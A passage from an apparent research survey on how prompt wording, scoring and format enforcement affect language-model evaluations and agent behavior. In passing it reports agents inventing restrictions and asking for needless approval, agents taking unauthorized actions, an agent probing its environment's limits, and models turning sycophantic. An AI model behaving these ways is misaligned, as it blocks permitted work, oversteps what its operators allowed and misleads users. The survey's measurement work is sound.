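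Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. For multiple-choice questions, the usual scoring method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and ignores what the model would write. For questions about stories, the usual method counts the words the model's answer shares with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets only half the credit when the reference is "50 years". Hua and colleagues scored the answers with these methods, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference.

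On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under the usual scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the model judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The paper gives the range with the judge as 17 points, which can't be right, because 12 values with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. The correct range may be 1.7 points.

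Hua and colleagues also checked whether the models ranked in the same order under each template. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the order was identical. Each row compares the same four models, except the MATH row, which compares all seven.

| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
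| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

For GPQA Diamond, the paper reports a correlation of 0.90 for all seven models under judged scoring and 0.15 for four models under the usual scoring. A fairer comparison uses only the four open models, whose correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.50 with judged scoring. Most of the difference between 0.50 and 0.90 probably reflects the three added commercial models, which are stronger and easy to rank above the rest. The improvement for the four open models is large, but their order on the hardest questions still depended on the template.

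The multiple-choice templates help explain why the usual scoring did so badly. One requires a reply that begins "I have chosen option", others end with "Response:" or a similar cue, and four of the twelve label the options with numbers instead of letters. A scorer that compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next word could mark a model wrong when it was about to write the sentence the template required. These templates require different forms of answer, so they aren't equivalent rewordings of a format instruction.

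A good scoring script can avoid much of the problem without a model judge. For MATH, the script recognized different ways of writing the same expression, and the rankings were as stable as they were with the judge. But the MATH templates were also an easier test, because they differed mainly in headings such as "Problem" and "Task" and in the worked examples.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

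Stable accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, as with safety judges' verdicts. When Salinas and Morstatter added a space to the prompt, more than 500 of ChatGPT's answers changed, but its accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.4% or 78.5%, a net loss of roughly 10 to 20 answers. Their parser tried to read badly formatted replies, so rigid matching probably doesn't explain most of these changes. Some could be random variation between runs, since they relied on temperature zero to keep the outputs constant, which it may not do.

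Hua and colleagues' own human check also found changes in individual answers. Three students judged the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, using one model per benchmark. The answers were all correct or all wrong for 73% of the questions. At least one template changed the result for the other 27%, and for 48% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues cite the 73% as evidence that templates have minimal impact. That is reasonable for average accuracy, but less so for an operator who needs each customer to get the right answer. Some of the changes could also be random variation between runs, which they did not measure.

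In *When Format Changes Meaning*, Kang, Baek and colleagues found that minor formatting changes still led GPT-4o to make different predictions on inputs with the same meaning. The difference between average accuracy and individual answers also helps reconcile this finding with those of Hua and colleagues.

A model judge also makes mistakes, particularly with free-form answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Hua and colleagues' judge agreed with the students at 0.92 overall but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA. The students agreed with each other at only 0.69 on that benchmark, so it was often unclear what counted as a correct answer.

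*Lost in the Request* (2026) examined the errors of a GPT-5.6 model that answered questions about emails. The researchers rewrote users' requests in ten communication styles and had another model judge the answers. In 44 cases, the model answered the original request correctly, but the judge marked its answer to the rewritten one wrong even though the model had the right email. Some of the errors in the study came from faulty reference answers or a judge that was too strict. But six of the 44, a small number, would remain under better scoring because the model had misread the request, either giving the wrong kind of answer or claiming that the answer was missing. Neither mistake appeared among the other 74 errors in which the model had the right email.

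The clearest evidence that scoring isn't the whole explanation comes from an experiment that ruled out format errors. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, asked Qwen3.5 models of different sizes to choose an incorrect option in multiple-choice questions. They counted whichever of A, B, C and D the model scored highest as its answer, so the scorer could not misread a reply. They also tested three wordings of the opening instruction. Wording mattered most for models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Smaller models mostly ignored the instruction, and the one larger model mostly followed it.

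### When the wrong format is a failure

Specifying the purpose of the measurement resolves part of the dispute. A researcher who wants to know whether a model understands chemistry should accept "The answer is B" as readily as "B". For an operator whose software accepts only the letter, the longer reply is a failure. Hua and colleagues told their judge to ignore explanations and consider only the final answer. Their results are good evidence that templates affect average knowledge scores less than earlier studies suggested, but they don't show how often replies had the required form.

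The opposite mistake is to blame the model for every rejected reply. If an operator's template specifies the reply "I have chosen option B" but the operator's software accepts only a lone "B", the model has followed its instructions and the fault is in the software. This mismatch probably caused some of the swings that Hua and colleagues removed.

An operator can avoid both mistakes by counting unreadable replies separately from wrong answers. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review mathematical projects, does this for replies that should consist only of "aligned" or "misaligned". Its scorer ignores capitalization and surrounding spaces but allows no other variation, and it never infers a label from an explanation. Unreadable replies lower the accuracy figure and are also reported as a separate failure rate. How a study treats such replies can change its conclusions. In Weng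 and colleagues' test of safety judges, counting them as changed verdicts more than tripled Gemini's excess flip rate.

These experiments mostly reword the message that contains the task, not a system prompt. NVIDIA's developer documentation divides a prompt into a preamble of general instructions, the problem, and a format instruction. In a deployed product, the operator would usually write the preamble and the format instruction, and the problem would come from a user or a stream of documents. Hua and colleagues and Maiti and Chowdhury reworded the operator's parts and left the problem unchanged. Maiti and Chowdhury's instruction also applies unchanged to every news text, like a deployment instruction in an automated pipeline. Liu and Meng rewrote the requests themselves, as did *Lost in the Request*, so their results are less direct evidence about operators' wording. A format rule in a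 system prompt might also behave differently from the same rule in the task message, because it has more authority but may be further from the text the model is answering.

### Enforcing a format

Operators can get readable output without relying on wording. OpenAI's API has a setting that forces a model to produce valid JSON. Schema enforcement is stricter and also lets the operator specify which fields a reply must have and which values each may take. A model writes by scoring possible next pieces of text, and the software can rule out any piece that would break the format. Farajidizaji and Raina's restriction to four letters is a simple version of this.

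Enforcing the output format would have prevented Qwen's missing brackets, whichever wording Maiti and Chowdhury used. A schema could also have limited the label to the four categories and required exactly three phrases. But an ordinary schema can't ensure that the phrases appear in the article. The operator can check that afterwards with a script, but a script can't confirm that the label is right.

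A model's label can depend on the wording even when its output format is valid. Hermes 3, one of Maiti and Chowdhury's stable models, produced valid JSON in at least 98% of replies under every wording. Its label stayed the same across three reruns of the original instruction for 97.2% of texts, but rewording 1 produced the same label as the original only 90.1% of the time.

The model can also ignore an instruction without breaking the format. For each model, Farajidizaji and Raina looked at the questions from a school reading test that it answered correctly when asked normally. When told to choose an incorrect option, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still chose the correct one for 95.7% of these questions. The 27-billion-parameter model did so for 4.2%, and a program would have accepted the format of all these answers.

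Enforcing an output format can also change the model's answers. Salinas and Morstatter gave ChatGPT the same prompt, which asked for JSON, with OpenAI's JSON setting on and off. Accuracy was 73.2% with the setting on and 78.5% with it off. Their parser tried to read invalid JSON, so an operator with stricter software would have gained less from leaving the setting off. The model dates from 2023, and the result may not hold for current models, but it gives operators a reason to measure accuracy with enforcement on.

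A schema that allows only "urgent" or "routine" gives the model no way to report that a message is unclear. Kumar's instruction to always choose a letter created the same problem through the prompt's wording, and many models guessed. An operator can add "unclear" as a permitted value, though the model still needs an instruction about when to use it. Without that option, the software receives a valid label even when the model guesses, so no parsing error reveals the guess.

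## Rewordings that changed little

Some large effects of wording shrank once Hua and colleagues corrected the scoring. Four other studies found that rewording barely changed behavior on at least one measure. These small differences are hard to interpret, because the wording may have had little effect or the test may have been too small to detect an effect.

### One sentence about approval

Many long-running agents summarize their conversation history when they run out of room for it, then drop most of the history and continue from the summary. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked in these summaries for invented restrictions, requirements or bans that appeared in neither the rules nor the user's request. One summary listed asking for approval as the next step before publishing a draft, although the agent was free to publish without it.

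The agents' system prompt included the sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with "Only actions that the rules or the user's request say need approval require it" and changed nothing else. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, ran simulated office and coding tasks under both prompts. A program flagged suspicious summaries, and two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 independently checked them. The first test used 24 task templates, and a repeat used 60 new ones.

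| Outcome | First test: old → new | Repeat: old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an invented restriction | 5.0% → 1.8% | 1.8% → 0.3% |
| Sessions with a request for approval that wasn't needed | 14.5% → 5.8% | 12.6% → 4.6% |
| Sessions with a request for approval that was needed | 53.6% → 52.9% | 57.4% → 57.3% |
| Sessions with an unauthorized action | 3.9% → 3.5% | 6.4% → 6.8% |

Chu also matched summaries by model, task and random seed. Of 1,862 pairs in the first test, 76 had an invented restriction only under the old wording and 14 only under the new one. In the repeat, the counts were 59 and 9 of 3,305 pairs. The new wording therefore greatly reduced needless caution, but it did not significantly change how often agents acted without permission in either test (p = 0.52 and 0.29).

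The old sentence leaves the agent to guess which actions need approval, while the new one states where to find the requirements and rules out any others. Judged by Weng and colleagues' six points, this changes the default rule, because an action that nobody has mentioned no longer needs approval. In Chu's tasks the two sentences call for the same approvals, since the rules or the request always name every required approval. At a company with unwritten approval rules, the new sentence could stop an agent from asking when it should. Chu acknowledges this risk but did not test it.

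Chu therefore changed the instruction as well as its wording, and the drop in invented restrictions may be a sensible response to the added rule. The drop may also be largely limited to three report-writing templates, which accounted for 91 of the 94 invented restrictions under the old prompt in the first test.

### Reworded dilemmas

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, asked models what to rescue first. In one question, rain is falling on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolor, and only one can be moved under cover right away. The painting is in more danger, but models often choose the dog. The researchers call this pattern Protection Mode.

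To check whether the result depended on phrasing, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite each of their 285 questions once. Two other models compared each rewrite with the original, and the researchers dropped any that either model rejected, leaving 262. They also read 50 of the rewrites and found no change of meaning. Most studies of users' wording describe less careful checks. The system prompt stayed the same, so the results are only indirect evidence about operators' instructions.

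Each model answered each version four times. The table shows how often three of the four models chose the person or animal.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |

All three intervals include zero. The fourth model, Jev 1.13, which returns a choice instead of text, changed the most, falling from 78.6% to 73.0%. A drop of that size is not evidence that wording has no effect, so the check supports that conclusion for three models at most.

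Changes in content had much larger effects, though these were measured on different models. When Li and colleagues inserted a sentence prioritizing living beings over property into a model's reasoning, four models chose the person or animal 19 to 38 points more often than after a neutral sentence.

Another experiment reworded a model's own earlier statements about which side faced more risk. This barely affected Qwen3.5-27B, which chose the side at greater risk 39.8% of the time with the original statements and 38.8% with the reworded ones. Rewording lowered dots3-note-prev's rate from 97.1% to 91.4%, more than a third of the drop caused by removing the risk judgment altogether, which lowered the rate to 81.5%.

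### Three descriptions of a simulated participant

*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* compared three persona prompts that contained the same information and found that a score differed by up to 13.3 percentage points between them. The study's main score estimates how often simulated and original human participants lead to the same statistical conclusion. Its main experiments compared four prompt designs: one with no description of the model's role, one that told the model to act as a human participant, one that added demographic details to that instruction, and one that also added a life story.

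These designs changed some scores on one kind of task by far more than 13.3 points. For example, Gemini 3 Flash scored 51% on strategy games with no description and 20% with a life story. But the designs changed no model's overall score by more than 11.3 points. A 13.3-point shift is therefore modest for a score on one kind of task but would be large for an overall score.

### Same habits, different rates

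In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents a folder of records from a fictional public service, such as a city's budget round or a college's course catalog. The system prompt let the agent decide what to do. The researchers then reworded two of these prompts.

| Original | First rewording | Second rewording |
|---|---|---|
| "Do what you want." | "It is entirely up to you what you do." | "Do whatever you would like to do." |
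| "You have no assigned task." | "There is currently no task for you to complete." | "No task has been assigned to you." |

These are nearly equivalent, though "currently" suggests that a task may follow. Each rewording had ten runs per scenario on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, across four scenarios, for 320 runs in total.

Rewording the prompt did not change the kind of text each model wrote. Llama still wrote only generic filler. Qwen still wrote little, but what it wrote agreed with the records. The frequency of particular responses varied much more. In the college scenario, Qwen wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under "Do what you want," 0% under one rewording of that prompt, and 100% under the other.

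Chance can't plausibly explain a split of ten runs to none. But the agents had no way to address a user, so Kozachek and Srivastava used a program to search the agents' written thoughts for statements that they needed an instruction. If a rewording changed how Qwen phrased its thoughts, the count could change without any change in what the agent did.

Rewording may not explain the changes in how much Llama produced. In the city-budget scenario, Llama created a file or set itself a task in 53% of runs under "Do what you want." The two rewordings gave 80% and 100%, but rerunning the original prompt also gave 100%.

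One of the less stable behaviors, testing the limits of the environment, matters for safety. In an earlier trial in a nearly empty folder, one model did this about three times per run under the original prompts and almost never under the rewordings.

An agent can also seem robust to rewording because the prompt has little effect on what it does. Nine models produced something in 17% of runs with the open-ended prompts and 19% with a prompt that asked for something different, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." With an explicit request for a summary, the rate was 86% across all ten models in the study, so the agents could respond to a specific instruction. But if a vague instruction has so little effect, rewording it will probably have little effect too.

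### The smallest effect each test could detect

The standard error of a difference is the typical size of its error from chance. As a rule of thumb, a test at the usual 5% threshold has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that is 2.8 times the standard error. The table applies this rule to the published figures, and the values in its last column are approximate.

| Measure | Change found | Change the test would usually detect |
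|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions in Chu's repeat | +0.4 points | 1 point |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro's choice of the person or animal | −3.0 points | 5 points |
| Kimi K3's choice of the person or animal | −1.1 points | 7 points |
| GLM 5.3 Flash's choice of the person or animal | +2.1 points | 10 points |
| A rate near 50% in one *Read and Ignore* scenario, ten runs per wording | Varies | 60 points |

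McMillan detected no effect from a rule's position in a context file, but the test ruled out only effects above about 6 points, so the result is consistent with this range.

Chu's test is the most sensitive of these, but an increase of one percentage point from the starting rate of 6.4% would still mean about one-sixth more unauthorized actions. Chu notes that the experiments were not designed to rule out worse safety outcomes.

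A test designed for that purpose sets a limit in advance and checks whether the whole interval falls inside it. With a limit of 2 points in either direction, Chu's repeat would pass, because its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.3 to +1.1, but none of the three intervals from Li and colleagues would pass. Chu's interval is probably too narrow, though, because it treats the pairs as independent when they come from only 60 templates.

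### When changes cancel out

An average can stay almost the same while many individual outcomes change, as happened when Salinas and Morstatter added a space to a prompt. If rewording an instruction makes *b* of *N* cases go from compliant to non-compliant and *c* cases go the other way, *b* + *c* outcomes change, but the compliance rate changes by (*c* − *b*)/*N*, which is small when *b* and *c* are close.

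change in the average = (*c* − *b*)/*N*

share of cases that changed = (*b* + *c*)/*N*

A null result for the average shows only that similar numbers of pairs changed in each direction (*b* and *c*). In Chu's repeat, sessions with an unauthorized action rose from 244 to 260 out of 3,840. If the p-value of 0.29 comes from the same paired test as Chu's main result, the outcome differed in about 200 pairs, with an unauthorized action appearing in roughly 108 and disappearing in roughly 92.

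Those changes don't necessarily come from the wording. Rerunning an experiment unchanged can also change individual cases while leaving the total the same. In another part of the study, Chu restarted agents from 52 saved summaries, four times each, and later repeated the procedure with the same summaries and random seeds. The agents asked for confirmation in 128 of 208 runs both times, but for 15 of the 52 summaries, the number of runs in which they asked was different the second time.

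The rescue questions show the same pattern. Under each wording, GLM 5.3 Flash chose the person or animal at least once in four runs on 40.1% of questions, though not necessarily the same questions. Even with the original wording, its choice varied between runs on 38% of the full set. Li and colleagues do not report how many more questions changed between wordings than would change between reruns of the same wording.

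Their average also covers 262 separate rewrites, one for each question. If some rewrites favored the dog and others the painting, the effects would largely cancel. The average effect could therefore be small even if individual rewrites had large effects, and an operator with a single system prompt would get the full effect of its wording.

Gains and losses also cancelled out in the participant simulations, although those prompts differed in content as well as wording. Adding a life story barely changed the average score across 45 findings about human behavior. Agreement with the human results rose by more than 2 points for 15 of those findings and fell by more than 2 points for 11. A researcher interested in one finding could therefore have gained or lost accuracy without seeing it in the average.

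## How large the variance is and what drives it

The results of a wording test also reflect how hard the tasks are and how much the model varies between reruns. Studies that don't separate out these factors can make the effect of wording look much larger than it is.

### Splitting up the variance

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for separating these sources of variance. It applies to any outcome scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, such as whether the model answered correctly or obeyed a rule.

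total variance = variance between test items + variance between wordings of the same item + variance between reruns of the same wording

Let *Y* be the outcome, *D* the test item and *P* the wording. With E for an average and Var for a variance, the formula is:

Var(*Y*) = Var[E(*Y* | *D*)] + E[Var(E(*Y* | *D*, *P*) | *D*)] + E[Var(*Y* | *D*, *P*)]

The item term is large when some items are hard under every wording. The wording term is large when success on a given item depends on how the prompt is phrased. The last term is noise from rerunning the same prompt on the same item.

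To estimate all three terms, a tester has to run each wording of each item more than once. Romanou and colleagues ran each only once, so they could split the variance into only two terms, and any rerun noise is counted as an effect of wording. A made-up test with four questions and four wordings shows how the calculation works.

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Variance within the question |
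|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Right | Right | 0 |
| B | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| C | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | 0.188 |
| D | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 0.250 |

The average variance within a question is 0.109. The model gets 9 of 16 answers right, so the total variance is 9/16 × 7/16, or 0.246, and the wording share is 0.109/0.246, or 44%. Part of that 44% could be noise, because the same table could result if the model were guessing on question D and were right half the time under any wording. Romanou and colleagues therefore describe their wording share as an upper bound.

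The study covered eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The share was about half for most of the six open-weight models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both released in 2025. These figures pool typos, stray quotation marks, added personas and paraphrases, all applied to benchmark questions, so they don't estimate the effect of an operator rewording a rule.

The share also depends on the test items. If every item were equally difficult, the item variance would be zero and the share would be 100%, however little the wording mattered. The share was over half on two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models have become similarly competent on these benchmarks, so they now differ mainly in robustness. Guessing on hard questions could also produce a high share.

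### A worked example from the coding rule

Tsuchida and colleagues' test of one coding rule in four styles gives a rough idea of what these quantities mean for an operator. Across the four styles, the compliance rates have a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 22.9 for Claude Sonnet 5. Suppose an operator can afford 250 sessions and wants to know how often the agent follows the rule on average over reasonable wordings. If the sessions are independent, the typical error is:

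error = √(wording variance / number of wordings + rerun variance / number of sessions)

The rerun variance is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four styles, where *p* is the compliance rate. For Opus 5, it is 0.196, which adds 2.8 points of error over 250 sessions.

| Test plan | Error for Opus 5 | Error for Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 sessions with one wording | 7.0 points | 23.1 points |
| Unlimited sessions with one wording | 6.4 points | 22.9 points |
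| 25 sessions with each of ten wordings | 3.5 points | 7.8 points |

Running more sessions with the same wording barely reduces the error, because the main uncertainty is whether that wording is typical. Spreading the same 250 sessions over ten wordings instead of one halves the error for Opus 5 and cuts it by two-thirds for Sonnet 5. An operator who has settled on a final text only needs to know how the model behaves with that text, so it makes sense to run all the sessions on it.

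The calculation treats the four styles as a random sample of what operators write, although Tsuchida and colleagues chose them because they differ. Four values also give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. Even for a random sample from a normal distribution, the 95% interval around 6.4 would run from about 4 to 24. The observed spread also includes sampling error, but removing it lowers the standard deviations only to about 5.8 and 22.7.

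A share of variance can be misleading. In the same data, differences between the styles' average rates account for about 2% of the variance between Opus 5's sessions and 16% of the variance between Sonnet 5's, but Opus 5's 2% still corresponds to a 14-point gap between the best and worst style, which most operators would care about. The shares in *Brittlebench* are much larger partly because they also include rerun noise and changes that cancel out across items.

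### The cases side by side

The table lists the main cases, and its last column shows how each study dealt with rerun noise. "Tested" means the researchers checked whether chance could explain the difference but did not subtract the noise from it.

| What changed | Same instruction? | Behavior | Size of effect | Rerun noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct or conditional coding rule (Tsuchida and colleagues) | Equivalent on an ordinary reading | Adding a comment to code | 14 points on Opus 5, 36 on Sonnet 5 | Tested |
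| Position of a coding rule (McMillan) | Equivalent | Adding a comment to code | None detected, but could have missed up to 6 points | Tested |
| Phrasing and clause order of a safety policy (Weng and colleagues) | Equivalent, with a human check | Safety verdicts | Average excess flips of −0.8% to 7.6% | Subtracted |
| Order of a guardrail's rules (Li, Zhao and Xiao) | Equivalent | Safety verdicts | 11% to 34% of cases inconsistent | Not subtracted |
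| Users' questions about rescues (Li, Chen and colleagues) | Equivalent, with a check by two models | Choosing the person or animal | −5.6 to +2.1 points | Tested |
| Request for JSON (Maiti and Chowdhury) | Near-equivalent | Valid JSON | From 98.6% to 30.9% on Qwen2.5 7B, little change on four models | Measured, too small to explain Qwen's drop |
| Open-ended system prompt (Kozachek and Srivastava) | Near-equivalent | Writing that it needs an instruction | From 0% to 100% in one scenario | Not subtracted |
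| Sentence about approval (Chu) | Different default rule | Needless requests for approval | From 12.6% to 4.6% | Tested |
| Strict or lenient safety policy (Weng and colleagues) | Different | Safety verdicts | 32% to 71% changed | Small next to the effect |
| "Refuse when in doubt" (Weidener and colleagues) | Different | Refusals | None on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 86 points on Nova Pro | Not subtracted |
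| Prompt of a reflection assistant (Nepal and colleagues) | Different | Validating the user | From 84% to 52% of turns | Not subtracted |
| Grok's tone instructions (xAI) | Different | Offensive posts | No published rate | Not measured |
| Answer templates (Hua and colleagues) | Different forms of answer | Accuracy | Standard deviation of 28 points, or 0.5 with better scoring | Not measured |

Average effects stayed below 8% in the one study that both had people confirm that the rewordings matched in meaning and subtracted noise. That study tested automated judges, so it doesn't establish an upper limit for assistants or coding agents. Most of the largest effects come from changes in meaning or from output formats. The clearest exception is Sonnet 5's 36-point loss under the conditional coding rule.

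In nearly every case with several models, the same edit can also have a large effect on one model and little or none on another. An operator would therefore learn little about the model it uses from an average over models.

### Obligation, checkability and capability

Changing the strength of an obligation has a large effect, but mostly because it changes the instruction's meaning. Weng and colleagues' strict and lenient policies differed in more than their verbs, so the effect can't be attributed to the verbs alone. A model that treats "must" and "should" differently is doing what the operator would want. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* found that some models hardly respond to the verb, which is arguably more worrying than a large response.

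A short addition can change a model's behavior far more than any paraphrase. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a study by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI followed an outdated context file in about 90% of their choices. One added sentence raised the share of choices that followed the project's code from 4.2% to 91.4%, but this effect came from new content rather than rewording.

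Being able to check a rule's outcome helps an operator find an unstable wording, but it doesn't make the model follow the rule more consistently. The reflection assistant did shorten its replies when the prompt set a limit, while it hardly challenged users when told to. But a script can check both the comment in Tsuchida and colleagues' test and the JSON in Maiti and Chowdhury's, and compliance with each varied greatly with the wording.

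The effect of a model's capability on this variance is harder to judge, because models near 0% or 100% compliance have little room to change. Comparing changes in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the compliance rate, is fairer. Lowering the log-odds by 1 would cut a compliance rate of 50% to 27%, but a rate of 95% only to 87%.

On this scale, the gap between the best and worst style of the coding rule is about 0.7 for Opus 5, 2.5 for Sonnet 5 and 4.2 for gpt-oss-120b. Sonnet 5's greater sensitivity compared with Opus 5 is therefore not an artifact of where its rates lie. gpt-oss-120b may be the most sensitive of the three, even though its spread was only 20 points compared with Sonnet 5's 54, but its lowest rate is based on about one successful session.

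Other results mostly suggest that stronger models are steadier. GPT-5.6 Sol had no excess flips as a safety judge. In Farajidizaji and Raina's test, wording mattered most for mid-sized models, because the smallest ones mostly ignored the instruction. In *Brittlebench*, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 11.5 points of accuracy and the 70B version lost 5.7, but Qwen 3 8B lost more (6.6) than the smaller Qwen 3 4B (4.6). GPT-5 lost 5.1 points and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.6. Letting Opus 4.5 reason step by step reduced its average loss under three kinds of typing and spacing error only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

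### Which kinds of rewording matter most

Romanou and colleagues sorted their changes into four groups. The table shows the accuracy lost, in points, under the worst change in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Six open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, missing words, odd spacing | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.1 to 9.4 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 to 21.6 |
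| Added persona, emotional appeal or explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 to 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0 to 1.2 |

The comparison uses the worst result in each group, which tends to make typing errors look more harmful because their group has six changes and the others have three. The typo setting was also severe, with a 50% chance of altering each word, so it doesn't resemble text that an operator has proofread. Paraphrase is the most relevant group for operators, and it barely lowered most models' accuracy. It raised the accuracy of two Llama models by about 2 to 3 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase by GPT-4o may make a question easier by standardizing its language.

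GPT-5 is the exception, but its drop may have little to do with paraphrasing. Every change except padding, even extra spaces around punctuation, lowered its score by at least 3.5 points. This suggests a common cause, which the paper does not identify.

Some of the drop in scores from padding may be due to misformatted answers. When the prompt contained worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, well below what random guessing usually gives on multiple-choice questions. The scoring software accepted only a letter inside a particular tag, so many replies probably contained no answer it could score.

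Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, found nearly the opposite about paraphrase. They gave agents math problems and questions that require reading several documents, then changed each question in five ways. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the agents' final answers 19.69 percentage points more often than reordering, reformatting or adding an irrelevant sentence, even when the changes were matched for how much text they altered. The figure is an average over 68 combinations of model, benchmark and reasoning method.

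The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Zhang and Guo counted changed answers, while Romanou and colleagues' table reports lost accuracy, where answers that become right can offset answers that become wrong. Romanou and colleagues' typos and quotation marks are also harsher than Zhang and Guo's layout changes. Zhang and Guo report no reruns of the unchanged question, but this matters less than it would for a raw rate, because noise affects both kinds of change and largely cancels in the difference between them.

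The quality of the paraphrases is a bigger concern. Qwen2.5-3B, a model with only 3 billion parameters, wrote them, and a slightly larger Qwen model checked that they kept the question's meaning. When a model from another company reviewed a sample of the judging decisions, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations. By contrast, three human annotators rated Romanou and colleagues' paraphrases, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

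The gap also depends heavily on which agents are tested. It averaged 11.1 points across the 48 combinations without Qwen agents, which implies an average of about 40 points across the 20 combinations with them. On Qwen2.5-14B, which Zhang and Guo had held back for a final check, the gap was only about 1 point where they expected it to be clearest.

The paper also reports that half of a subset of 28 combinations had no positive gap, but its main analysis has only four such cases among all 68, so the two analyses can't be using the same scoring. It is reasonable to conclude that changing content words can alter an agent's answer more than changing the layout does, but the 20-point figure is not a good guide to how much more.

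A small experiment on alignment evaluations, posted online without peer review, aimed to rank kinds of rewording by their effect on behavior closer to what operators care about. It tested 14 models for honesty, attempts to persuade and sycophancy, using 26 variations of each of seven user prompts. The hypotheses were that changes in tone and sentiment would matter more than typos and formatting, and that larger models would vary less. The results showed neither pattern.

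Presenting a request as hypothetical was the only change with a consistent effect. It made models more sycophantic, especially weaker ones, though a few old Llama models drove much of that trend. It also slightly changes what is being requested. The experiment repeated each original prompt 20 times, and on sycophancy almost all models changed more between wordings than between reruns. But it ran each variation only four times, so a yes-or-no score for one prompt could move only in steps of 25 points, and the experiment might easily have missed a real ranking.

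These results don't support a general ranking. Heavy typos almost always do damage, but operators can remove them by proofreading. The effect of the edits that operators actually make, such as replacing a word or moving a clause, seems to depend on the model and the sentence.

### What might cause the sensitivity

Researchers have proposed explanations at different levels. Two look at calculations inside the model, and one treats prompts as a way of directing attention.

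Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, start from the fact that a model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates it layer by layer before predicting the next word. Let **h** be the hidden state, Δ**h** the difference between the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning, and *g* the gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in **h**. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line, gives:

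change in log probability of the next word ≈ *g* · Δ**h**

size of that change ≤ ‖*g*‖ × ‖Δ**h**‖

If two prompts had nearly the same hidden state, the product on the right would be close to zero and the model would treat them alike. Liu and Chu found that an image classifier pulls pictures of the same kind of object together in many of its layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones. Liu and Chu argue that the model learns each phrasing separately because nothing pulls equivalent phrasings together.

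The growing distance makes a different answer possible but doesn't guarantee one. If the difference between two hidden states is at a right angle to the gradient, the limit can be large while the predicted change is zero. The figure of 70 may also exaggerate the divergence, because some of the growth could come from the vectors getting longer. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1, which keeps any two within a distance of 2, so a distance of 70 shows that the language model's vectors weren't scaled this way. A straight-line approximation is also reliable only for small differences.

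When Liu and Chu forced the hidden states of two prompts to match at one layer, the model became less sensitive to the differences between the prompts. This supports their account, though one would expect the outputs to be more alike when the later layers receive the same input. Typos separated the hidden states most, followed by spacing and punctuation errors, then paraphrases. That order agrees with *Brittlebench*. Liu and Chu suggest that typos have the largest effect because they break words into unfamiliar fragments. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters, so their account is untested on the models most operators use.

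Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked at combinations of words instead. "Green hand" can mean a beginner, a meaning that neither word has alone. To measure such an effect, they mask words and compare the model's score for the correct answer, *v*. For two words, the effect of the combination is:

effect = *v*(both words) − *v*(first word only) − *v*(second word only) + *v*(neither word)

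If the four scores were 3.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the effect would be 2.4. The same method extends to larger groups of words.

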